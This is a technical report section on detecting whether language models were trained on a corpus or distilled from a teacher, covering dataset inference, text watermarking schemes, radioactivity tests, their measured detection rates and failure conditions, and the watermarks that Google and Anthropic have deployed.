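The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test depends on pooling many passages. With a million passages, a correlation of 0.01 gives a t-statistic of about 10. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models and obtained p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. They also found strong evidence that one widely used Pythia model had trained on a different version of the Pile from the one in its documentation.

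The publisher can't use this test, since only the original developer knows the order of the training data. The teacher model's owner could use it, but the experiments covered models fine-tuned from the original weights. For the test to work on a student trained only on the teacher's answers, the student would have to pick up the order of the teacher's training data from those answers.

### A corpus behind a teacher

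None of these studies looked for a corpus in a language model that had trained only on synthetic or distilled versions of it. Maini and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tested models that trained on the disputed text itself. Zhou and colleagues came closest, but their suspect models trained directly on GPT-written answers, and the test looked for those answers rather than GPT's own training data. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, defines the task as checking whether a model trained on a dataset despite later changes to the model, whereas laundering changes the data before the model trains on it.

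A rough calculation suggests that pooling could still help after a rewrite. It uses the average single-text AUCs from Ertan and colleagues' experiment with fine-tuned models and Wikipedia articles, and assumes that the scores follow bell curves of equal width. To catch 80% of the models that used the corpus at a 1% false-positive rate, a t-test would need the following number of texts.

| The model trained on | AUC for one text | Texts needed in each set |
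|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 0.68 | about 50 |
| Lighter rewrite | 0.60 | about 160 |
| Heavier rewrite | 0.53 | about 1,800 |

The publisher has far more than 1,800 articles, but finding 1,800 held-out articles that match them is difficult. After the heavier rewrite, the trace of training is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so a mismatch of the same size could double it or cancel it. The trace is probably smaller for a pretrained model or a student trained on a teacher's answers, so the match would have to be closer.

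The missing experiment would not be hard to run on a small scale. Researchers could split a collection of articles at random, train a teacher on each half, train students only on the teachers' answers, and test every student for both halves. For each half, the students of the other half's teacher would be the right innocent models for comparison, because they would have learned from the same kind of articles in the same way.

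## How does watermarked text mark the model trained on it?

Membership inference and dataset inference both depend on a guess about how a model would treat the disputed text if it had never trained on it. A watermark removes most of the guesswork, but someone has to add it before the text is released. The program that generates the text uses a secret key to favour certain words, and a model that never trained on the text should not favour the same ones. AI companies developed watermarks to recognise text written by their own models, and their use against distillation is a side effect.

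### Choosing words with a key

The watermarking scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 sorts words into green and red. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Suppose a model has just written "house prices" and, for the next word, gives "rose" a probability of 70%, "climbed" 20% and "soared" 10%.

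1. The program feeds the key, the last few tokens and each candidate token into a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same inputs.
2. A candidate is green if the output falls below a set level. With a level of 0.5, about half of the vocabulary is green.
3. The program adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the model's score for every green token. With δ = 2, this multiplies a green token's weight by e², or about 7.4. If "climbed" is the only green word of the three, its probability rises from 20% to 65%.
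4. The model draws the next word from the altered probabilities. The last few tokens have now changed, so the word after that has a new green list.

Readers notice nothing odd when watermarked text says that house prices "climbed." But anyone with the key can recompute the green lists and count how many of the text's words are on them. Green words make up about half of ordinary text and well over half of watermarked text.

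The bonus makes "climbed" appear more often than the model would have chosen it. Distortion-free schemes avoid this distortion by leaving the probabilities alone and replacing only the source of randomness. A language model normally uses random numbers to pick its next word. In the Gumbel-max scheme, which Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner proposed, the program instead uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate. It then picks the candidate with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that candidate. The following example uses invented values of r.

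| Word | Model's probability p | Keyed number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| climbed | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| soared | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.006 |

"Climbed" is chosen, although the model gave "rose" a higher probability. Across all possible keys, each word is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it. To detect the watermark, the program recomputes r for every word in a text and adds up −ln(1 − r). This value averages 1 per word in ordinary text, but it is 2.3 for "climbed."

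SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini, is also distortion-free but chooses each token through a knockout tournament. It draws candidates from the model's own probabilities, uses the key to give each one a series of zeros and ones, and favours candidates with more ones over successive rounds. In ordinary text, about half of these numbers are ones.

All of these schemes work only when the model gives more than one next word a substantial probability. After "Los", a model may give "Angeles" a probability of 99.9%, and then the key makes almost no difference.

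### What the student picks up

A student trained on watermarked text learns many small word preferences that the key creates, but not the key itself. For example, it learns that "climbed" follows "house prices" more often than it would in ordinary text. Distortion-free schemes also leave these preferences, because they are neutral only on average over many keys. If the owner keeps using one key, the scheme favors "climbed" every time the phrase comes up.

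*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect "radioactivity", a term from earlier research on images. The green list after "house prices" is unrelated to the one after "share prices", so the student favors green tokens only in contexts that appeared in the watermarked text. An ordinary watermark detector therefore picks up very little in the student's output. The paper's test recreates those contexts. With open-weight access, the tester feeds watermarked text to the student, records the token the student rates most likely at each position, and counts how many of these predictions are green.

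Write N for the number of predictions, G for the number that are green, and γ for the share of green tokens that the key would produce by chance. The test statistic is

z = (G − γN) / √(γ(1 − γ)N)

Suppose half of all tokens are green by chance and the student makes 10,000 predictions. If it was not trained on watermarked text, about 5,000 of them should be green, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 10,000) = 50. If 5,200 are green, z = 200/50 = 4, and the p-value is about 3 in 100,000.

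The student in this example favours green tokens by only two percentage points. With 1,000 predictions, the same preference would give z = 1.3 and a p-value of 0.10, so testers score as many tokens as they can, sometimes millions. They don't need held-out articles or reference models, because the expected 50% comes from the way the key assigns colours.

### Counting each phrase once

The calculation treats the 10,000 predictions as separate coin tosses. But if "the city" occurs 500 times and the student predicts "council" each time, the key assigns the same colour every time, and the tester has counted one toss 500 times. If the 10,000 predictions are 1,000 different ones, each repeated ten times, the standard deviation is 158 instead of 50, and 5,200 green predictions give a p-value of 0.10, which is weak evidence. To avoid this error, the tester must count each combination of preceding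 tokens and predicted token only once.

Repetition can also cause false positives, because language models can copy from earlier text. If a watermarked article contains "house prices climbed" in its first paragraph and "house prices" again in its fifth, any good language model will predict "climbed" the second time. That word is probably green, because the watermark favors green words. So the tester scores a context only the first time it appears in a text. When prompting the student to write new text, the tester also ignores contexts that already appear in the prompt. Sander and colleagues prove that with these precautions, the green count for a model that never trained on the watermarked text follows the expected binomial distribution.

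This is true on average over all keys, but the owner's particular key may happen to make the tokens in some common phrases green. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of a key that makes ordinary text 50.5% green. This adds only 1 to z over 10,000 tokens, but it adds 10 over a million, so the test would flag almost any model, even one that had not been trained on watermarked text. To avoid this, they try 50 keys on text without a watermark and keep the one whose p-values are spread most evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for such text. They then checked the false-positive rates of the chosen keys on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

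### Catching a student

Sander and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model write 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, about 14 million tokens, with a fairly strong green-list watermark. They then fine-tuned another Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary text. With access to the second model's weights, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked.

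The tester didn't need to know which answers the student had trained on. When the student had trained on only 0.1% of the watermarked text the tester held, the p-value was around 10⁻⁶, though it varied by almost two orders of magnitude either way. At 10%, it fell below 10⁻³⁰.

Black-box access makes the test weaker, because the tester can't read the student's prediction at every position in a chosen text. The tester instead has to prompt the student to write and then score the phrases that are common in the teacher's watermarked output. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that this can reach a p-value of 10⁻⁵ without any knowledge of the student's training data, if at least 10% of that data carries the watermark. With open-weight access and the same 10%, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰.

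The same work varied the training setup, with all of the fine-tuning data watermarked and 10,000 tokens scored each time. The p-value was about 10⁻²¹ after one pass over the data and 10⁻³⁵ after four. Full fine-tuning gave about 10⁻³², and a memory-saving version of LoRA gave 10⁻¹¹. Teachers with 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters all produced p-values of roughly 10⁻³¹ to 10⁻³², so the teacher's size hardly mattered. A student trained on text without a watermark had a p-value of 0.5.

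All of these experiments used a green-list watermark, which distorts the teacher's writing. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether distortion-free watermarks also reach a student. Its watermark is a version of Gumbel-max that switches at random between two keys as it generates text, because the original gives the same answer every time a user repeats a question. The detector gives more weight to words that are hard for a language model to predict, because the key had more influence on them.

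In the distillation experiment, a 14-billion-parameter teacher wrote solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, once with each of three watermarks (Gumbel-max, TextSeal and SynthID-Text) and once without a watermark. The researchers kept only complete and correct solutions to problems that the student couldn't already solve, which left between 1,991 and 2,408 solutions per scheme. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student on each set with LoRA. Accuracy on a school mathematics test rose from 64.5% to between 75.2% and 79.9%, and the students trained on watermarked solutions did about as well as the one trained on unwatermarked solutions.

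All three watermarks left a clear trace in the student. For TextSeal, the p-value was about 10⁻¹¹⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁴ without the extra weight on uncertain words. Gumbel-max left the strongest trace per token when the students trained on equal amounts of text. But the test conditions were ideal, because all of the student's fine-tuning data carried the watermark, and the tester had the student's weights and used those same solutions in the test. A company that suspects a rival would usually not have all of these advantages.

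When all of the training data is watermarked, the student's own writing may be enough to reveal that it was trained on that data. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. Two such teachers, OLMoE and a DeepSeek model, each continued 40,000 short openings from web pages, and a Llama-3 student without mixture-of-experts was trained on each teacher's output. The detector flagged 79% of the texts written by OLMoE's student and 81% of those written by DeepSeek's, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% when the same teachers had no watermark. A watermark can therefore pass between model families, which subliminal learning does only weakly. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that even a teacher that returns only scores, not text, can leave a detectable code in its student.

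These tests establish that training text came from a particular teacher, but only if the teacher's owner turned on a watermark beforehand. They don't establish how the text reached the student, since it may have been collected from the open web.

### Marking text before publication

A watermark key replaces the randomness in a language model's word sampling, so a newspaper can't use one directly on articles its reporters write. But the publisher can have a language model rephrase each article with a watermark and publish the rephrased version. If the mark survives training, the publisher can test whether a model was trained on those articles.

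Benchmark owners have a similar interest and can rephrase more freely, since the style of test questions matters little. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) rephrased the questions of three benchmarks with a Llama model and a green-list watermark, using a different key for each benchmark. In one rephrased question, "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", 73% of the tokens were green. On ARC-Easy, one of the three benchmarks, language models scored about the same on the rephrased questions as on the originals and ranked in the same order. On a sample of MMLU, a broader knowledge test, one small model's score rose from 38% to 42%, but rephrasing without a watermark also raised its score.

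They then pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of web text, with the benchmark questions mixed in a varying number of times. When contamination raised a model's accuracy on ARC-Easy by 5%, the test gave a p-value of about 0.001. For models that had never seen the questions, p-values were close to 0.5, as expected. This is one of the few tests of radioactivity in pretraining instead of fine-tuning, although commercial models train on at least a thousand times as much text.

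The test needs the suspect model's next-token predictions, so either the weights must be public or the developer must run it. The resulting p-value is not the probability that the model did not train on the benchmark, although the study mistakenly describes it as an upper bound on that probability. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) reports a method for fine-tuned models that needs only queries, not the weights, and has a proven limit on its false-positive rate.

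*Leave No TRACE* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also relies only on the suspect model's written answers. The owner rewrites a dataset with SynthID-Text and a private key, releases the rewritten version, and later asks the suspect model questions from it. The test, TRACE, scores the 40,000 least predictable of the 100,000 tokens the suspect writes. Across four question-and-answer datasets and three models fine-tuned on them, the p-values ranged from 10⁻¹⁷² to 0.05. The two weakest results, 0.05 and 0.03, both came from Phi-3. When several owners mark their data with different keys, TRACE can also identify whose data the developer used.

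*STAMP Your Content* (2025) has the owner rephrase each document several times with different watermark keys, publish one version and keep the rest private. Later, instead of looking for green words in the suspect model's predictions, the owner checks whether the model predicts the published versions better than the private ones. If the owner chose the published version at random, a model that wasn't trained on it would not systematically predict it better, as with a canary. The private versions act as held-out data that match the published text in subject and style, which the publisher in the dataset inference example lacked.

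*Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses no key. Its method, SPECTRA, has a language model write several paraphrases of each document. A separate scoring model, which was not trained on the documents, gives every version a membership score based on that version's most surprising tokens. The owner publishes a paraphrase whose score is close to the original's. To test a suspect model, the owner divides the published version's score by the original's, once using the suspect's scores and once using the scoring model's, and runs a t-test on the difference between the two ratios.

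SPECTRA detected every dataset that small Pythia models had trained on, although each had just 500 documents and made up less than 0.001% of the 5 billion tokens of additional training text. The usual membership tests had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.56 at that scale. SPECTRA requires token probabilities, which a closed model's developer might have to give to a court-appointed expert. Its p-value also depends on the assumption that a suspect model that hadn't trained on the dataset would score the paraphrases relative to the originals just as the scoring model does. A random key would make this assumption unnecessary.

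Watermarking doesn't help with articles that developers have already collected, and a newspaper might object to the errors it can introduce into new ones. To mark passages from *A Christmas Carol*, Fernandez and colleagues rephrased them with a small Llama model. Scrooge's joke to Marley's ghost, "There's more of gravy than of grave about you", became a remark about gristle and flesh, without the pun. In another passage, Scrooge's "very low fire" burned "with a fierce intensity", yet an automatic measure of similarity in meaning scored the passage 0.925 out of 1. A publisher would need editors to check every article for such errors.

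Better models make fewer errors but leave a weaker mark, because they assign higher probability to their top word choices. When the same researchers had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite short computer programs, at least 90% of the programs still worked, but the detector found none of the watermarks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. News articles allow more freedom in wording than code but less than fiction, since names, figures and quotations must stay the same.

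### When innocent models prefer the green words

A publisher could try to strengthen the mark without damaging the text by generating several rephrasings of each passage and publishing the one with the most green words. WaterMax, a published scheme, works this way. It doesn't change the model's probabilities, so each draft reads like the model's normal writing.

With some watermarks, a publisher testing whether a model trained on its text can get a false positive. Fernandez and colleagues had a model rephrase 300 excerpts from Dickens, producing about 100,000 watermarked tokens, and ran the radioactivity test on a model that had never trained on them. The p-value was 0.93 with an ordinary green-list watermark and 0.76 with a version that compared several possible continuations during generation, so neither result suggested training. With WaterMax, it was 10⁻⁶, which would wrongly count as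 very strong evidence that the developer had trained on the text.

Suppose the publisher has two drafts of a sentence, one beginning "The council rejected" and the other "Councillors have rejected". The word "rejected" is green after "The council" but red after "Councillors have", and the publisher keeps the first draft because it has more green words. Given "The council", a model that was not trained on the publisher's text will also predict "rejected", and its prediction will count as green. It would have made a red prediction in the other draft, but the publisher discarded that draft.

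An ordinary green-list watermark doesn't have this problem because the program chooses "The council" before it looks up which words are green after it. The key therefore sets the probability that the next word predicted by a model that wasn't trained on the watermarked text is red. The binomial calculation depends on this order, and choosing between finished drafts reverses it.

A small bias is enough to produce such a false alarm. If the test scored all 100,000 tokens, a p-value of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to only about 50.75% green predictions. A publisher could introduce this bias accidentally, for instance by having its software regenerate any article whose watermark is too weak. The benchmark study by Sander and colleagues suggests having people choose between several watermarked versions of a question. This is harmless if they choose the clearest wording, but it would introduce bias if they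 chose the version with the strongest mark. Shetty and colleagues warn of a similar error in their method, SPECTRA. If the owner always published the paraphrase with the highest membership score, the test would flag models that had never trained on it. SPECTRA avoids this by balancing paraphrases that score above the original with ones that score below it.

Testing with other, unused keys would not reveal the error, because the publisher selected the drafts with the real key. But the publisher can run the test on models that came out before the marked text did. Those models cannot have trained on the text, so a very low p-value for any of them means the test is faulty.

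### Can a publisher's mark pass through a teacher?

In the publisher's hardest case, a teacher trains on the watermarked articles and a student trains only on the teacher's answers, so the mark must survive two rounds of training. None of the text experiments described here tested this. In the TextSeal and *WoE* experiments, the teacher put its own watermark into every answer, so the student trained on the mark at full strength. In the experiments with benchmarks, TRACE and SPECTRA, the suspect trained directly on the marked text.

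Outside text, researchers have come closer to an owner's mark that passes through a teacher model to its student. *BitMark* (2025) watermarks the output of image generators. When the researchers fine-tuned a second model of the same design on watermarked pictures, the detector caught 99.7% of the second model's own pictures at a 1% false-positive rate. A third model trained on those pictures might well pick up the mark too. *RaMark* (2026) watermarks tables of data, such as customer records, so that the owner can still detect the mark after someone trains a generator on the table and uses it to produce a new one. Most existing marks disappear in this process because the generator learns overall patterns instead of individual records. RaMark builds the mark into those patterns, so it persists in the new table. This comes nearest to the goal, but the researchers tested the regenerated data,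 not a student trained on it.

Text is probably harder, because a green-list mark consists of thousands of separate biases in word choice, one for each phrase. The teacher passes on a bias only if its answers use that phrase, which is unlikely if the developer's questions are unrelated to the news.

A rough calculation shows how much of the mark could be lost even when the subjects match. Suppose the published articles are 70% green, a teacher trained on them predicts 52% green tokens in the same contexts, and a tenth of this two-point excess reaches the student, making its predictions 50.2% green. To reach z = 4, the publisher would need 10,000 predictions from the teacher but a million from the student, all in different contexts. A large archive could supply that many. But if the key happened to make ordinary text 50.5% green, that bias would be more than twice the student's excess, so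 the publisher would have to check its key far more carefully than for a test on the teacher.

If the teacher's developer also watermarks its output, the publisher might instead try to prove the two steps separately. The publisher's key could show that the teacher trained on the publisher's articles, and the developer's key could show that the student trained on the teacher's answers. Together, these results still wouldn't show whether anything from the articles had reached the student.

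## How durable is the watermark's trace?

The clearest traces of a watermark come from experiments that give the tester advantages a suspicious company would rarely have, such as the student's weights or the exact answers it trained on. The tester also usually examines the student right after it learns from the teacher, while a real developer would probably keep training it. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar et al., 2026) studies a harder case, in which the tester can only send the student prompts and read its replies.

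An older test by Sander and colleagues covers the same case. It counts the words in the student's replies that the key favours, but only after phrases that also occur in the teacher's marked text. How often such phrases occur depends on the watermark's window, the number of preceding tokens that determine which words are favoured. With a one-token window, the key favours the same words after every "prices", so the student can learn them from each occurrence. With a three-token window, "as house prices" and "said house prices" have separate sets of favoured words. The student sees each phrase less often, and the tester finds fewer places to count.

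### Which way a text pushes a model

The new test, WM-Basin, measures how the student's replies would change another model if that model trained on them. The measure is the gradient, a list with one number for each adjustable weight, which gives the change in the weights that would make a text more probable. For a prompt x and a reply y, it is

g(x, y) = ∇ log p(y | x)

where p is the probability that the model gives the reply. If the student has picked up the key's preferences, its replies should push a model slightly in the same direction as the teacher's marked text. The teacher's owner looks for that push as follows.

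1. The owner takes a small public model, the probe, trains it briefly on unmarked answers from the teacher, and freezes it.
2. The teacher answers 512 prompts using its real key, and answers them again using each of 999 decoy keys, which the owner draws in the same way but never uses for customers. For each key, the owner averages the probe's gradients over the answers.
3. The suspect answers about 1,900 other prompts on the same subject, and the owner averages the probe's gradients over those replies too.
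4. The owner removes from all of these averages the directions that unmarked models share.
5. The owner measures how closely the suspect's direction matches each key's direction, and ranks the keys.

Without the fourth step, the ranking would be nearly useless, because any worked mathematical solution pushes the probe towards writing equations and a final answer much more strongly than the watermark pushes it. Suppose gradients had only three numbers, the first of which reflects mathematics in general. The suspect's average is (10, 0.3, 0.1), the real key's is (10, 0.2, 0.1) and a decoy's is (10, −0.2, 0.1). The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, is 0.99995 between the suspect and the real key and 0.9988 between the suspect and the decoy. Without the first number, the similarities are 0.99 and −0.71.

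Chang and colleagues collected replies from 43 public models that had never trained on marked text, found the 100 directions in which those models' gradients varied most, and removed those directions from all the other gradients. They get the p-value by counting, as in Chen and Du's test, but use decoy keys in place of innocent models. With 999 decoys, the p-value reaches its minimum of 0.001 only if the real key beats all of them. Preparing the 1,000 keys took about 450 GPU-hours for a 14-billion-parameter teacher, and testing each suspect took about 1.6 more. The test requires running the teacher with decoy keys, so an outsider would need the owner's cooperation.

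### Results on 1,200 students

The main experiment used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher with the TextSeal watermark. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models on 1,900 of its worked mathematical solutions, 50 times each, giving 1,200 students for each window length. Each test caught the following shares of these students.

| Window | New test, 1% FPR | Older test, 1% FPR | New test, 0.1% FPR | Older test, 0.1% FPR |
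|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 86% | 52% | 79% | 29% |
| Two tokens | 78% | 29% | 66% | 12% |
| Three tokens | 65% | 7% | 45% | 1.3% |

The averages cover students with very different detection rates. With a one-token window, the new test caught every student built from 13 of the 24 models at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Most of its misses came from six models that still scored below 20% on a school mathematics test after distillation. Chang and colleagues conclude that a developer can escape detection only by giving up the skill it wanted to copy. Their data mostly support this, but with a three-token window, students built from one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 87% on the mathematics test, and the new test caught only 24% of them.

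The older test also did better on some students. With a one-token window, it detected 88% of the students built from a small Gemma model, and the new test detected 7%. An auditor who can run both tests probably should, and should correct for the added chance of a false alarm.

The new test worked with other watermarks too. With SynthID-Text and a three-token window, it detected 78% of 50 students at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The older test detected 4%, or 6% when it gave more weight to words that are hard to predict. The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of watermark. The new test detected 30% of the students of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, the lowest rate for any teacher, and all the students of an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

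As with the green-list test, a false-positive rate that is correct on average over all keys can be wrong for the one key a company uses. Chang and colleagues tested each of their 1,000 keys on 129 sets of replies from unmarked models, flagging any p-value of 5% or less. The median key had a false-positive rate of 4.3%, but one key in ten had a rate of about 10% or more, and the worst had a rate between 23% and 26%, depending on the window. Part of this spread is chance, since with only 129 sets the worst key could reach about 13.5% even if every key had a true rate of 5%. The company can screen its key beforehand, as Fernandez and colleagues did, but 129 sets are far too few to confirm a rate of 0.1% for any single key.

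The owner also has to choose the key before seeing the suspect's replies. Someone who tried 1,000 keys on an innocent model would expect about one of them to rank first by chance. A company could show that it chose its key beforehand by depositing a digital fingerprint of the key with a third party on the day it starts watermarking.

### Where the trace disappears

In the main experiment, every solution the students trained on carried the mark. Chang and colleagues also mixed marked and unmarked solutions from the same teacher, using a three-token window. The new test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the solutions were marked, and it detected more than 90% of students only when at least 75% of the solutions were marked.

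This limit makes the test unlikely to flag a developer whose model innocently picked up a few marked chatbot answers from the web, but it also protects one who took a tenth of a model's fine-tuning data from a rival. Sander and colleagues' open-weight test detected students when only 5% of their fine-tuning text was marked, so much of the loss in sensitivity probably comes from reading only the student's replies.

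Detection also depended on the size of the LoRA adapter used in fine-tuning. At a 1% false-positive rate, the new test caught every student in this comparison at rank 512, the setting in the main experiment, but only 16% at rank 16. Rank 16 is a common choice, and the mixture-of-experts experiment described below used it. The main results therefore come from students with unusually large adapters, which gave them more capacity to learn the teacher's patterns.

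The tester must also guess what the rival copied. Chang and colleagues took 100 student models trained on the same mathematics collection and tested them with prompts on five subjects, rebuilding both tests for each subject. They measured the share of students caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Tester's prompts | New test, one token | Older test, one token | New test, three tokens | Older test, three tokens |
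|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same collection | 100% | 49% | 83% | 12% |
| Another mathematics collection | 74% | 49% | 38% | 7% |
| School mathematics problems | 14% | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| Programming | 5% | 19% | 4% | 2% |
| General chat | 1% | 4% | 1% | 4% |

Even school mathematics was too far from the original material. A company that suspects a rival of copying its programming skill would have to test with programming questions close to those the rival used. A low score on other subjects would not clear the rival.

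The system prompt also affected detection. In these runs, the tester used a neutral system prompt instead of the one the students had trained with. With a three-token window, the new test caught 45% of students at a 0.1% false-positive rate, even on new questions from the same collection. It caught 88% in a run that kept the training prompt.

Developers seldom stop after one round of fine-tuning, so the most serious problem is later training. Chang and colleagues trained the students further on unmarked data and tested them again. Before this further training, the new test caught at least 95% of the students at a 1% false-positive rate with a three-token window. Afterwards, it caught the following shares.

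| Further training | New test | Older test | Open-weight test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and science answers | 1% | 3% | 95% |
| Mathematics in eight languages | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on school mathematics | 93% | 0% | 100% |

Two passes over fewer than 2,000 ordinary examples were enough to hide the watermark from anyone who reads only a student's replies. The students also improved slightly at school mathematics.

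The watermark remained detectable after reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for its own correct answers, but this training barely changed the students. Their weights moved less than a tenth as far as in fine-tuning, and accuracy rose by about half a point. A longer run that taught the student substantially more might damage the watermark further. Compressing the students by storing their weights at 8-bit precision, or by deleting the smallest 10% of them, lowered the new test's performance by at most three percentage points.

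The open-weight column looks encouraging for an owner who can obtain the student's weights. Chang and colleagues interpret it that way in the body of their paper, arguing that marked training moves a student into a "watermark basin", a region of weights that later training does not easily push it out of. To measure the region, they trained one copy of a model on marked solutions and another on unmarked ones, and took the difference between the two as the watermark's direction. A small step along that direction destroyed the signal, while much larger steps along the direction of ordinary mathematical skill did not.

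However, the open-weight test in the table prompted the students with the same solutions they had been trained on. With other prompts, its detection rates fell by 41 to 87 points. According to the appendix, the result is therefore evidence that the students still remembered those solutions, not that the watermark survived in the weights. To use that memory for detection, an owner would need both the weights and a record of its teacher model's outputs to the rival.

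### Marks in the model, the scores and the sentences

A student must learn the watermarks in these experiments one phrase at a time. *WoE Wrote It?* uses a simpler pattern, in which the owner of a mixture-of-experts model draws a single green list, a quarter of the vocabulary, and trains three of the model's many sub-networks to favour those words. The mark is meant mainly to identify stolen weights, because it remains when the thief runs the model with ordinary software.

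The owner can check a text without querying the suspect model. The owner runs the text through its own marked model to see where the three sub-networks would have been active, counts the green words at those positions, and compares the count with the number expected from an unmarked copy of the model.

The detector also flagged about 80% of the texts written by distilled students, probably in part because the green list is constant. A student can then learn a general preference for certain words instead of a separate preference after every phrase. The 80% rate is for single texts of a few hundred tokens, whereas WM-Basin uses about a million tokens from each suspect. An owner with a hundred texts would have much stronger evidence than one flag provides.

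A constant word list makes careful calibration more important, though, because an innocent model that happens to favor those words would be flagged repeatedly. When the researchers set their threshold using only the unmarked teacher's text, aiming for 1% false positives, it flagged 4.7% of human-written texts for one teacher. Setting it with four kinds of innocent text brought the rates back to about 1%. The watermark also made the teachers' writing 14% less predictable to another model on average and lowered their accuracy on standard tests by 0.4 points.

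Further training weakened this mark more slowly than WM-Basin's. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary web text, the detector still detected 60% to 66% of the texts the marked models generated, down from over 90%. The experiment did not include further training of the students, so it doesn't show how long the mark would last in a distilled model.

When a teacher model only grades its student's answers, the student has no watermarked text to copy. *Radioactive Feedback* puts the watermark in the grades. The owner secretly chooses a preferred option for each of several either-or choices, such as whether a solution ends with "Therefore" or "So", or whether a program works top-down or bottom-up. If an answer is good enough, the teacher adds 5 points out of 100 when it uses the preferred option and subtracts 5 when it uses the other. As the student trains to raise its scores, it gradually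 adopts the owner's preferences.

With four such choices at once, students took the preferred side between 7.6 and 15.4 percentage points more often than students with ordinary grades. The pairings included a 30-billion-parameter Qwen student graded by GPT-6 Astra. The test for the mark compares a student's score with those of 100 reference models from the same family that never received marked grades. All eight marked students scored higher than every reference model, which gives each a p-value of 1/101, the smallest possible with 100 references. None of 40 models from other families crossed the threshold, but that result is still compatible with a false-positive rate of about 7%.

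The larger difficulty is that four either-or choices allow only 16 codes. A code that differs from the student's in one choice scores half as high on average. The marked students scored between 6.6 and 8.3, and the thresholds were 1.15 and 1.50, so half the score would still count as a detection. If two companies marked the same four choices with random codes, a student of one would be flagged as a student of the other in roughly 5 cases out of 16. More choices would reduce the risk.

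Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the stylistic preferences but did not erase them, and 1,024 steps of it left the preferences about solution methods essentially unchanged. A company using this protection would also give adjusted scores to customers who use its model as a grader and expect honest ones.

Semantic fingerprints mark how an answer is put together. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) represented the meaning of an answer's last sentence as a graph of the quantities, actions and results it relates, regardless of wording. The model's owner chooses a private set of these graphs for one subject and trains the model to end its answers on that subject with sentences that fit them. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 ordinary questions on the subject and accuses it if more than 22 answers fit.

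The threshold rests on an estimate that an innocent model's answers fit no more than 2.95% of the time. With 100 questions and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it is

100 × 0.0295 + √(50 · ln 1000) ≈ 21.5, rounded up to 22

To test distillation, Sun and colleagues trained student models on 1,000 answers from a marked 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and varied how many were about school mathematics, the marked subject. With only 50 mathematics answers, 57 of the student's 100 replies fit the private graphs, and this number levelled off around 90 as the share of mathematics grew. Their fingerprint failed when the training set contained no mathematics. Five earlier fingerprints, most of them based on secret questions with set replies, failed at every share.

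This is much less than the 75% that WM-Basin needed to catch nearly every student, probably because all 50 answers teach the same habit. But a model that never trained on watermarked answers could also construct sentences this way. The 2.95% estimate comes from a limited set of unmarked models, and a rival model trained on textbooks with similar concluding sentences could exceed it. Each new subject also needs its own set of graphs.

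Deliberate attempts at removal can weaken marks of all these kinds, in some experiments almost to nothing.

### The marks already in use

Google has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (August 2026) announced a version of SynthID-Text for Claude. Anthropic says the key works with "a few words that come before" each choice, but has not published the exact settings. If that means a window of several tokens, the three-token results above are a better guide to Claude than the one-token results.

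Article 50 of the EU's AI Act prompted the change by requiring companies to mark AI-generated content in a machine-detectable form. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but the code of practice that explains how to comply is voluntary, according to Arkolith's *Claude Text Watermarks Move AI Compliance Into Copy-Paste*. About 190 organisations have signed the code. Systems already on the market have until the end of the year to comply, according to AI World's *Anthropic starts watermarking Claude's output* (2026).

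The marking duty also covers images, audio and video, so Google has more to mark than Anthropic, according to an article from United Nations University. Those who publish AI-generated text have a separate, narrower duty. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that they must disclose that the text is AI-generated only when it informs the public on certain matters of public interest, and not when a person has genuinely reviewed it and takes legal responsibility for it.

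Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to Europe. According to the latest version of its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark covers current models and several older ones, including those customers use through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable under some settings.

The watermark is meant to help people recognise AI-generated text, and neither of Anthropic's two pages on it mentions distillation. A detected mark means that Claude was probably involved in a text at some point. It doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, and it doesn't identify the user, the organisation or the conversation. So even if Anthropic found its mark in a rival's model, it couldn't tell from the mark which account had collected the answers.

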